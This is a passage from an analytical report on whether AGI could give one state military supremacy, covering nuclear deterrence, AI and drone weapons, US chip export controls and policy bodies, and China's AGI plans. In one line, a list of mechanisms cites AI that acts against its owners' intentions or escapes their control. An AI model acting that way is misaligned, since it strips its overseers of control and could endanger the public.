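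An attack on another state's nuclear command would have to be reliable, because the attacker could not risk a failed first attempt. The planners of the Stuxnet malware faced a less demanding task. Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at an isolated Iranian nuclear plant, probably after someone carried it in on a USB stick, but its planners could have tried again if it had failed.

Fearon also expects the damage to be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow up with bombs or overthrow the government. The defender could separate its systems more strictly, use printed tables of random codes and program missiles to need no contact after launch. Pimpale agrees that an outright takeover of early-warning systems is unlikely. He worries more that AI could find flaws that an attacker could use to delay or confuse them. Missiles fired on a low path from nearby submarines cover 2,000 kilometres in ten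 minutes, so a short delay could matter a great deal, but only if the attacker had already found the weapons it needed to destroy.

### Mass autonomous weapons

Aschenbrenner imagines billions of drones, some the size of mice, that could slip into enemy territory and sabotage its nuclear forces. A model could design them quickly, but the state would then need factories, materials, power supplies, a way to carry very small machines over long distances, and communications that survive jamming. Fearon points out that every new weapon requires thousands of small decisions, first by its manufacturers and then by the armed forces that learn to use it. People in different parts of these organisations want different things and know things that others don't. Automation could remove some of these problems, but someone would first have to build the automated factories.

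Fearon accepts that drones, even without AGI, have already helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine hold back Russia. He thinks AGI could help a state take territory that its nuclear-armed rival doesn't regard as vital, or help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. If both sides had AGI, he expects it would favour the defender, because better targeting would increase the danger to attacking troops, who have to cross open ground.

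Scharre (2026) argues that drones and AI threaten American dominance because cheap versions let smaller states and armed groups hit targets they could not reach before. His evidence includes the recent conflict with Iran. This is a good reason to doubt that any country can keep the current generation of drones to itself, but it is weaker evidence about weapons that only a superintelligence could design.

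### Faster economic growth

AGI could also give a state the money and factories to outbuild its rival. Aschenbrenner considers economic growth of tens of percent a year plausible once robots can do physical work. In a RAND growth model, the effect is much smaller, with AI agents adding 3.8 percentage points to annual growth. If two economies started at the same size and one grew at 2% a year, after ten years the other would be about 44% larger with RAND's extra growth, or more than 11 times as large if it grew at 30% a year.

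The gap could become permanent if the leader kept reinvesting its gains. In a separate report, RAND calls this a "decisive economic advantage", which arises when better AI, wider use and new investment reinforce one another. Growth on this scale would require power stations, mines and construction as well as software.

Wealth gives a country little control over a nuclear-armed state. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet Fearon considers it quite secure against invasion because of its nuclear weapons. A much richer country could still pay for the satellites and interceptors that Pimpale describes, and its rival might be unable to afford the countermeasures.

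### Could nuclear deterrence survive?

Fearon's argument is stronger than a list of countermeasures, because the attacker needs every part of its plan to work and the defender needs only a few weapons to survive. Suppose the attacker has to destroy 100 independent targets and has a 99% chance of destroying each one. Its chance of destroying them all is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

The attacker would have a 99% chance of total success only if it had about a 99.99% chance against each target. Real failures are not independent, since one faulty sensor network could make many attacks fail at once. Missile defence might also stop a few surviving weapons. Fearon's deeper objection is that nobody could know the true probabilities. A disarming strike would happen once, against an enemy that was trying to deceive the attacker, and no government can rehearse the whole operation. Simulations would depend on assumptions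 that nobody could check.

A nuclear power that suffered a large conventional defeat could still threaten nuclear war. Fearon compares war between non-nuclear powers to wrestling, where size, strength and skill matter most, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, where each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can outbid the stronger one if it cares more about the outcome. A state with AGI might therefore win many smaller disputes without being able to force China or the United States to surrender something vital.

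Aschenbrenner answers that a superintelligence might invent something we can't foresee, perhaps even a way to deactivate nuclear weapons remotely. This possibility deserves some weight, because people in 1900 could not have planned against the atomic bomb. Fearon replies that if we assume AGI can do anything physics permits, we can imagine endless threats and no defence against them. He concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could control leaders' minds, but says nuclear strategy would probably not be the main concern in that case.

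Fearon and Pimpale cannot settle whether AGI would give one state military supremacy by listing inventions, since there may be unknown countermeasures as well as unknown weapons. Timing seems to be a more useful test, because Fearon's countermeasures work if the defender notices the danger and builds them soon enough. Pimpale expects a lagging state to fall behind because each new silo would cost more to build than the leading state would spend to defeat it. He also thinks accurate, low-yield warheads could reduce deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands, which would weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons. On present evidence, AGI seems more likely to make a secure second-strike capability more expensive to keep than to eliminate it altogether. A government that wrongly feared losing that capability might still consider a preventive attack.

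### How long a lead would last

The arguments so far assume that the leader keeps its AGI to itself. Aschenbrenner doubts that American companies could do this. He writes that Chinese spies could steal the algorithms and use them to train a comparable model. Stealing the weights would be quicker, since China could then run the AGI without training its own.

Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. CNAS advises the United States to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first.

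Stealing the leader's model would narrow the gap but might not close it. Running the model takes chips and electricity, and the country with more of both could run more copies and improve them faster. The leader would also keep any satellites, factories and weapons that its AGI had already helped to build. The risk of espionage is therefore a strong reason to doubt that AGI would give one state supremacy if the state's lead consists only of software, but a weaker reason once the state has had a few years to use that lead.

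### Turning capability into power

The foreign-policy analyst Jacob Stokes, in CNAS's report on superpowers and AGI, identifies five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China:

1. Faster economic growth and greater productive capacity.
2. More power over what people around the world read, see and hear.
3. Weapons and other military capabilities that did not exist before.
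4. Serious failures in which AI acts against its owners' intentions or escapes their control.
5. Political effects that follow from the other changes.

Only the third is directly military, and the fourth could weaken the leading state. The fifth could strengthen or weaken it. If AGI put many people out of work, for example, the resulting unrest might take up a government's attention and money.

Stokes argues that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. The state would have to apply it to particular valuable tasks, and AGI would have to do them more cost-effectively than the alternatives. Sometimes this could prove unworkable. A navy might have a model that designs excellent submarines, for instance, and still wait years for a shipyard to build one.

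To turn AGI into military power, a government would probably have to coordinate the model, factories, weapons programmes and commanders under one plan. This gives a government that wants supremacy another reason to direct an AI laboratory.

### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan that August. The Soviet Union did not test its own until August 1949, so for four years only the United States had what was by far the most powerful weapon in the world.

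Japan surrendered within days of the second atomic bomb, although historians disagree about how much the Soviet entry into the war contributed. The nuclear monopoly also made it easier for the United States to cut its armed forces from about 12 million people to about 1.5 million in two years. In April 1949, the United States joined NATO and promised to help defend Western Europe, where the Soviet Union had far more troops.

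The atomic bomb did not force the Soviet Union out of Eastern Europe. Moscow rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, and in February 1948 communists took full power in Czechoslovakia. That June, Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but they could not carry atomic bombs. The Western allies supplied the city by air until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. Fear of the bomb did not stop him from starting the crisis, though it may have discouraged him from shooting down the transport planes.

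This was partly because the United States had converted little of its scientific lead into military power. It had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948. Crews needed roughly two days to assemble one, and until 1948 only about 30 bombers could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of American officers chaired by General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40% but would not by itself bring surrender.

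US officials also did not know how long their nuclear lead would last. In July 1949 the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had given Soviet intelligence details of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet weapon closely followed its design.

An AGI could help its owner design weapons, run factories and build a better AGI, whereas the first atomic bomb did nothing to help American factories make the second. A state might therefore turn a lead in AGI into military power much faster than the United States did with its nuclear lead in the 1940s. Truman also never tried to disarm the Soviet Union by force, though some Americans urged him to, so nobody knows what a more ruthless government could have achieved with 50 bombs.

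## How Washington made AI leadership a national security priority

The argument for militarisation also depends on governments believing that AGI would bring a great military advantage and acting on that belief. American officials have called AI leadership vital for years, but they say the same of many other goals. A real security priority should show up in official doctrine, the budget, law and what the government will give up for it. Sacrifices are probably the best evidence because, unlike a speech, a ban on chip sales costs American companies billions of dollars and may bring retaliation from China.

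### Official doctrine

In 2018 Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. Its mission, according to the executive director's letter in its 2021 *Final Report*, was to maintain the American advantage in AI. The commission warned that China could overtake the United States within a decade. It wanted the armed forces to be ready for AI by 2025, federal spending on civilian AI research to reach $32 billion a year by 2026, and American chipmaking to stay two generations ahead of China's. Most of its proposals concerned AI that soldiers and intelligence officers could use soon, which shows that the commission saw military value in AI, but not necessarily in AGI.

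President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 came closer to addressing AGI because it dealt directly with frontier models. It made the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute the main federal contact for companies that test such models, and told intelligence agencies to give high priority to identifying foreign spying on American AI developers. An accompanying framework prohibited agencies from using AI to remove humans from decisions about nuclear weapons.

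*Winning the Race*, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, predicts that the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. By this standard, a country could win by selling more chips and models than its rival, without being the first to build AGI. Most of the plan's measures concern faster permits for data centres, fewer regulations and exports of American AI. One would give the Pentagon priority access to commercial computing power in a national emergency.

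Trump put this more briefly in 2026, when he said that whoever wins AI wins. His later statements are harder to interpret because of Executive Order 14434, which he signed on 29 September 2026. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) explains that the order tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in most of their own documents.

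### The proposal for an AGI "Manhattan Project"

The most explicit official proposal for a national AGI project came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC). Congress created the USCC in 2000 and appoints its 12 members, who can advise but not legislate or spend. In ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, commissioner Mike Kuiken says the USCC's job is to look further ahead while Congress deals with immediate problems.

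The USCC asked Congress to establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter that contains the proposal, also recommends that Congress let the government sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It further recommends that the defence secretary give supplies for AI a "DX" rating, the highest priority under American defence procurement rules. A chipmaker must fill a DX order before any lower-priority order, so the project could get chips before ordinary customers.

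Companies could have kept their ownership under this plan. Its long contracts with priority supplies resemble Aschenbrenner's joint venture more than the original Manhattan Project, which the army ran entirely. The proposal would lie somewhere between tailored access and state direction on the scale of militarisation, depending on the contracts.

The USCC gave very little evidence that China was racing to build AGI. Its chapter describes Chinese work on military AI, including unmanned systems and decision support, and both government-led and "ostensibly private" efforts to build advanced models. In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely found only a handful of references to AGI in the 793-page annual report, all of them in the recommendations. Yet commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Lovely argues that if Helberg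 had evidence for this, the report should have included it, but he does not claim that China isn't racing.

Lovely also found basic technical errors, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. The definition of AGI matters more for a project of this size. The USCC defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans, but adds that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that only matched people would meet the first half and fail the second, so Congress would not know when the project had succeeded.

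AGI funding was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations in 2024, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. It is not among the ten main recommendations of 2025 described in The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*, which include a "Quantum First" goal for 2030. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) quotes the commission's prediction about "whoever leads in quantum (and artificial intelligence)", with AI now in brackets. The USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) has separate chapters on space and electricity, but none on AI.

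The 2026 report may still recommend an AGI programme, because one of the ten recommendations concerns advanced technologies, including AI, and is in a classified annex. The public part of the report concentrates on other matters. United Daily News' *美國會報告* (2026) mentions 30 recommendations, including protecting sensitive data, strengthening semiconductor production and helping Taiwan resist Chinese pressure, but no AGI programme. Congress has not created such a programme.

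### Money and new federal bodies

The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is the closest match to the commission's proposal. The order compares it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. It directs the Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, to connect government supercomputers and federal scientific data in a single platform. Researchers would use the platform to train scientific models and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate experiments. In December, 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed agreements to collaborate.

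The mission's stated aims are faster science, greater energy supplies and stronger national security, not AGI. An executive order also can't provide new money, because only Congress can. In July 2025 Congress had given the Energy Department $150 million for AI models for science. Kyle Chan, a researcher on Chinese industrial policy, told Congress in 2026 that the four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend about $650 billion that year. That is more than 4,000 times the department's $150 million, though the comparison leaves out its existing supercomputers and later grants. Even so, private companies pay for almost all of the American effort to build more capable general models, and their investors can decide how long it continues.

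The government could gain influence by ordering companies to cooperate instead of paying for their models. So far Congress has done little to authorise such orders for AGI. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the annual law on defence policy, requires the Pentagon to form an AI Futures Steering Committee. The committee must study possible paths to AGI, assess what rivals are doing and propose a policy for adopting and overseeing such systems. Its report is due at the end of January 2027. The mandate is good evidence that Congress takes AGI seriously enough to plan for it, but the committee cannot take over a company's model or fund a competing one.

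Trump created another body, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026 and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Its other leaders are the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent will also take part, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

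Despite its military-sounding name, the Super Intelligence Force is a task force that coordinates policy. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that it will not work as a research laboratory, and The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* reports that Trump did not say what powers it would have. Its first task is a report within 120 days, by 1 February 2027, on AI's risks and opportunities and the proper role of government. It will also examine how agencies learn about AI-related hacks and failures. In Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), Clayton argues that "the risk of not being first is high" because falling behind would increase the danger from America's adversaries. That belief gives him, as an intelligence chief, a reason to seek more control over AI companies later, whatever powers the task force has now.

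### How chip export controls work

The United States has given up more for its lead in AI through export controls than through any other policy. A company must obtain a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) before it sends a listed product to a restricted country. Officials either review applications case by case or apply a "presumption of denial", which means they refuse the licence unless the exporter makes an exceptional case. The controls also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, so TSMC can't avoid them by shipping Nvidia's chips directly from Taiwan to China.

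BIS identifies powerful chips mainly by their total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so

TPP = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800.

The first rules, in October 2022, restricted chips that exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Developers need fast connections because they train large models on thousands of chips at once. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections that it could legally sell in China.

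In October 2023 BIS stopped using connection speed as a criterion. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains that the new rules used performance density, or performance relative to chip area, which made it harder to divide a powerful processor into smaller ones. BIS also required licences for shipments to more countries to stop companies from routing chips through them. Nvidia then designed the weaker H20 chip for China.

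| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | Legal without a licence until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,370 | Licence required since April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |
| B200 | 36,000 | Restricted since its release |

The United States has also targeted chipmaking equipment, because Chinese companies with the right machines could make their own AI chips. It persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to restrict some of these machines, with mixed results. AFP's *US report says European giant, others sell to Chinese military-linked companies* (2025) describes a congressional finding that five big suppliers sold $38 billion of equipment to China in 2024, or 39% of their total revenue. As Washington tightened controls on American suppliers, ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron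 of Japan substantially increased their sales to restricted Chinese customers. Some of the sales that American companies lost therefore went to foreign competitors rather than leaving China short of equipment.

### From the H20 to the H200

The Trump administration first tightened the controls. In April 2025 it required licences for Nvidia's H20 chip, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on chips it could no longer sell as planned. But in July officials promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China.

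In December Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the proceeds. The H200 has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20 and faster memory. In January 2026 BIS issued a rule that replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips of this class. Exporters had to show that the sales would not cause shortages in the United States and that the buyers would not put the chips to military use. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. For each product, the total computing power shipped to China could be no more than half of the total shipped to American customers.

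That limit allows very large sales. If American customers had bought a million H200s, Chinese companies could apply for up to 500,000. The newer B200 remained off limits, but a buyer with enough electricity and space can partly compensate by using more H200s.

Actual sales seem to have fallen well short of this. Beijing discouraged its companies from depending on American chips, and Ta Nea's *Κίνα: Ο στρατός αναζητά προηγμένα τσιπ της Nvidia* (2026) reports that Nvidia says American restrictions have shut it out of China's data-centre market. The Greek newspaper also cites a Reuters investigation that found Chinese computing projects worth over $3 billion using restricted Nvidia chips. Weak enforcement may therefore have given China more computing power than the licensed sales did.

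### Rented chips

Chinese companies that can't buy AI chips may still be able to rent access to them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) traces the practice to a gap in the October 2023 rules, which banned exports to other countries "for" a Chinese company but did not explicitly mention rented computing. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, and data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers.

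BIS closed most of this gap with a rule that it released on 16 November 2026 and issued formally three days later. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use its chips to give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The limit applies to one data centre or several linked ones. Existing providers above it have 90 days to obtain a licence. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100 or H200 chips, which agrees with the TPP formula:

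12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760.

A company could do little frontier training with 750 H100s. At 40% of their theoretical speed, they would perform about 3 × 10^17 operations a second. *Two Loops*, a USCC staff paper (Luong, 2026), puts the computing used to train Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at 1.5 × 10^25 operations, and xAI's Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26. At that rate, training would take about 19 months for Qwen3-Max and 53 years for Grok 4. However, running a finished model requires much less coordination between chips, so a company might still be able to serve its customers from several small, unlinked data centres.

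The rule may face a legal challenge. BIS had previously advised that it did not regulate computing services, since the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also supported a bill to give it that power, which passed the House but not the Senate. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rule as an apparent expansion of the bureau's authority. BIS maintains that the 2023 ban covered rented computing all along, which would mean three years of rentals were illegal.

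The announcement also exposed a dispute within the administration. BIS, part of the Commerce Department, said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to act. Bessent had accused Commerce of moving too slowly against Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Commerce had begun investigating the company in 2024. In ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026), Trump suggests that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China.

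### What the chip sales suggest about the priority

The H200 decision is hard to reconcile with a belief that AGI is close and that the first country to build it will dominate the world. A government that believed this would have a strong reason to withhold the chips from China, since 25% of the revenue would not make up for a military defeat.

Nvidia and several administration officials also argued that Chinese developers who build their models on American chips and software remain dependent on a supplier that Washington can cut off, while Huawei loses customers and Nvidia earns more money for research. This fits the Action Plan's emphasis on market share. The weakness is that a Chinese developer could use H200s to train a strong model, then keep using both the model and the chips after the supply of new chips ends.

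A 2025 USCC proposal would have addressed this problem by replacing sales of controlled chips with cloud rental, so that American suppliers could monitor their customers and withdraw access. Washington did almost the reverse. It opened the way to selling H200s in January 2026 and restricted rentals ten months later. The January rule could allow sales of hundreds of thousands of chips, while the November rule required a licence for remote access to about 750. Both rules let officials refuse applications, so together they could still form a strict policy, though neither guarantees one.

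Congress was divided as well. The Senate's version of the 2026 defence act would have required exporters to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China, but Congress dropped the provision from the final law after Nvidia and the White House opposed it. Later bills would let Congress review chip licences and would press allies to match American controls.

Trade with China probably explains more of the changes than any shift in beliefs about AGI. Chinese limits on rare earths could damage American industry, and the truce of October 2025 gave Trump a reason to avoid new restrictions. Still, he allowed the remote-access rule to appear on the day he left for Asia, three days before he met Xi in Shenzhen. The administration has also accepted commercial costs at home. The American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* notes that in 2026 the administration restricted foreign access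 to Anthropic's most advanced models. AI leadership is a high priority for Washington, but Trump will bargain over parts of it. This supports the premise that the government sees AI as a source of military power, but it is much less clear that the government is acting on a belief in AGI.

### Whether denial targets the right competition

Some critics think chip controls reflect a mistaken idea of what the two countries are competing over. Chan told Congress that the United States "would hold the decisive advantage" if the competition came down to computing power and a race to AGI, but he thinks it does not come down to those things. Luong describes two cycles to explain why computing power may be too narrow a measure. In the digital cycle, Chinese companies publish models, people around the world adapt them, and the improvements attract more users. In the physical cycle, factories, robots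 and logistics networks use AI and produce data that developers can use to improve it.

Chip controls mainly slow the digital cycle by making large training runs harder. They have less effect on a factory that runs a small open model on ordinary hardware. Luong argues that China could therefore gain an advantage from industrial data even if American models stayed ahead on benchmarks. She leaves open whether Beijing chose this strategy on its merits or because it lacked chips. If the shortage explains the choice, the controls have worked in one sense, but have also pushed China towards an area where its huge manufacturing base helps it.

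The argument is weaker if AI agents do most research and engineering, because running large numbers of them would take many advanced chips. According to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), the commission also finds in its 2026 report that the gap in computing power remains significant, mainly because of the controls. It adds that the Chinese armed forces are still trying to obtain Nvidia's best chips for military AI, which they would have little reason to do if domestic ones were good enough.

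On military power, the critics' point about factories is more persuasive than their doubts about chips. If China can build drones, satellites and interceptors faster, the United States could keep its lead in frontier models and still lose much of the military advantage it expects from them.

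## What Beijing wants from AI, and whether it is pursuing AGI

Chinese leaders have described AI as a matter of national power since at least 2018. The second premise of the case for militarisation requires them to hold a similar view of AGI. China's published plans deal mostly with industry, public services and chips, and rarely mention AGI. Analysts disagree about whether these mentions point to a large effort or a minor research interest.

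### Two terms that are hard to translate

Some of the disagreement comes from the Chinese term 通用人工智能, which can mean "artificial general intelligence" or simply "general artificial intelligence". AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) warns that the term doesn't necessarily have the connotations of the English "AGI". The adjective 通用 is also the ordinary word for "general-purpose", and officials use it in 通用大模型 ("general-purpose large models"), which companies already sell. Such a model can write both emails and computer code without being as good as a capable human at most cognitive tasks.

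The Chinese word 安全 covers both safety from accidents and security against enemies. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reports that in April 2025 Xi Jinping wanted AI to develop in a 有益、安全、公平 direction. The official English text of a speech that November, *Jointly Forging a Sustainable and Brighter Future* (Xi, 2025), uses the phrase "beneficial, safe and fair". For a speech in July 2026, ECNS's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) uses "secure and controllable". An English reader could take "safe" to mean preventing accidents and "secure" to mean national defence, although both words probably translate 安全.

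### Official plans from 2017 to 2025

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan describes AI as a new focus of international competition and notes that developed countries see it as a way to protect their national security. According to ChinAI Archive, China aimed to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025 and lead the world in AI innovation by 2030. The output targets for the core AI industry at those dates were 150 billion, 400 billion and over 1 trillion yuan.

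AGI, or something like it, appears in the 2017 plan as a research topic. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, quotes the phrase as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" and concludes that the Communist Party has counted AGI as part of the "frontier" from the beginning. The phrase shows that Chinese planners had the concept in 2017, but not how much money or attention they meant to give it.

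The Politburo, the party's main decision-making body, briefly mentioned 通用人工智能 in April 2023, when it told officials to value its development and guard against its risks. ChatGPT had come out five months earlier, so the Politburo may have meant models like it rather than a machine that matches humans.

In March 2024, Premier Li Qiang announced the AI Plus initiative, which is meant to spread AI through the whole economy. The State Council published detailed instructions for it in August 2025. According to Meta-Guide's *China's Accelerated Rise in AI Power and Global Competition*, the government wants adoption of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The instructions describe AI as a force for "a revolutionary leap in productive forces", in Jamestown's translation. Jamestown quotes passages about AI agents, scientific models and "AI-native enterprises", and argues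 that the State Council "effectively designated applied AGI as a national modernization benchmark". But none of the passages it quotes from the instructions contains the Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, and agents that do routine work such as handling invoices could help meet the adoption targets without bringing AGI any closer.

### The five-year plan that began in 2026

China's legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan in March 2026. Five-year plans influence budgets and officials' careers, so a new phrase in a plan carries more weight than a phrase in a speech. In the passage on AI technology, the planners promise to encourage work on multimodal models, agents, robots and swarm intelligence, and to 探索通用人工智能发展路径. In *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua translates this as "explore development paths of artificial general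 intelligence", using the same English term as Silicon Valley.

Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls the plan's mention of AGI the first explicit reference in a major national policy document. AI Safety in China calls it the first since the Politburo's remark in 2023. The Chinese term is older than either account implies. It appeared as a research topic in the 2017 plan, but in 2026 it became a task in the country's main plan for the economy and society.

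*China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that AGI gets less than half a sentence in a 140-page document and infers that the planners probably don't understand its importance. Trivium suggests instead that Beijing isn't convinced that making current models larger is the only route to more general AI, and that it may not want to base national strategy on a disputed concept. The word "exploring" would suit a government in that position because it doesn't commit anyone to a date or a method.

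The rest of the plan is much more concrete. AI Safety in China finds that the previous plan treated AI mainly as a field of frontier science, whereas the new one focuses on putting it to productive use. The planners want China to make its own high-performance chips, basic software and computing infrastructure, and then to use AI to raise productivity across industry. They also promise "extraordinary measures" to make China a leader in AI, quantum technology and other advanced fields, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). The defence publisher Janes says the plan prioritises the PLA's move towards "intelligentised" warfare, which relies on AI and unmanned systems.

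Officials mostly measure progress in money and adoption. The head of the state planning commission expects AI-related industries to produce over 10 trillion yuan by 2030. The Nation's *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan* (2026) puts their output at just over one trillion yuan in 2025, with growth of more than 30% expected in 2026. If both figures measured the same thing, output would have to grow by about 58% a year from 2025 to 2030, so the larger figure probably includes many businesses that use AI but don't develop it.

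Planners also worry about jobs. They want to monitor AI's effect on employment and fund retraining, and they are counting on AI to create new work. In CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), the researcher Ruby Scanlon says the government "was really pushing this diffusion agenda", meaning the spread of AI through the economy. A system that could do most cognitive work as well as people would make the employment problem far worse. That gives Beijing a domestic reason to be cautious about AGI, though a leadership that feared a military defeat would probably accept the unemployment.

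### What Xi has said

At a Politburo study session in October 2018, Xi called AI a strategic lever for winning the initiative in global technological competition and told scientists to venture boldly into uncharted parts of the field. At a second session, in April 2025, he urged the Politburo to 占领先机、赢得优势. Jamestown translates this in one place as "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage", and in another as "gaining the upper hand and securing an advantage". The Chinese is closer to getting in early and gaining an edge, which any government would want in an important industry, though the word "decisive" in the first translation might remind an English reader of Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage.

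He did call for national mobilisation at that session. United Daily News reports that he wanted China to use its "new whole-nation system", in which the state directs institutes and companies towards a common goal, to master advanced chips and basic software. AEI's *China's AI Strategy* notes that the state broadcaster's headline on the session stressed self-reliance and an "application-oriented approach". China would need better chips to build AGI, but it could also want them for self-driving lorries or as protection against further American export bans, so the call to master chips does not show that it is pursuing AGI.

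Xi sounded more urgent on 8 July 2026, when he told the country's leading scientists that the rise of AI both spurs people on and puts pressure on them (形势催人，也逼人). Nine days later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, he compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and a powerful horse that needs a rider. He said that AI must always remain under human control and that countries should oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in this field, a criticism of American export controls. He was speaking in front of foreign guests, so his pledge on human control is limited evidence of what Beijing will do.

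Xi's message had hardly changed by the autumn. On 30 July the Politburo asked officials to press on with AI Plus, develop an "intelligent economy" and improve AI governance, according to Harbin Radio and Television. On 18 November Xi (2026), in *Forging Ahead with Resolve Toward a Bright Future for the Asia-Pacific*, offered foreign executives China as a "super-sized innovation testing ground". The next day Xi (2026), in *Building an Asia-Pacific Community and Writing a New Chapter*, called for "the broad application of AI" and didn't mention AGI. That omission is weak evidence about military ambitions, because he was speaking at a trade summit. The July speech to scientists and the Politburo's instructions are better evidence, because they were addressed to the people who would do the work.

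### The case that Beijing is pursuing AGI

Jamestown's best evidence comes from below the national level. In 2020 the Beijing city government and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, with Peking and Tsinghua universities as partners. Its founder, Song-Chun Zhu, had returned to China after a career at the University of California, Los Angeles. The institute's task is to build "general intelligent agents" with core human cognitive abilities, which is AGI in the strong sense, however the term is translated.

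Other local programmes are harder to interpret. In 2023 the city of Beijing published measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI", which covered brain-inspired systems as well as shared data and computing. Anhui province had a three-year plan for "general AI" and co-hosted a competition for innovative applications that attracted more than 300 teams, with subsidies for winners who moved to the province. Inner Mongolia also held a competition for innovative applications, with over 120 companies taking part. Most of the entrants were probably applying general-purpose models to local industries, and the name "general AI" probably reflected the fashion of the time.

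Jamestown argues that AGI and practical use are compatible and that the party wants both, because applications bring growth and legitimacy while research could eventually give China its own AGI. This is a fair reply to the claim that AI Plus proves Beijing has no interest in AGI. But it also makes the theory hard to test, because if factory software and frontier research both count as parts of an AGI strategy, almost anything Beijing does with AI will confirm it.

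*Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reaches a similar conclusion from the statements of leading Chinese scientists, their research and government announcements. It finds that China has a "state-driven, diverse" plan that includes large language models and other routes to general AI, some of them inspired by the brain. An analyst who looks only for giant training runs could therefore miss part of the Chinese effort. If large language models prove a dead end, Western companies may struggle to switch to another approach.

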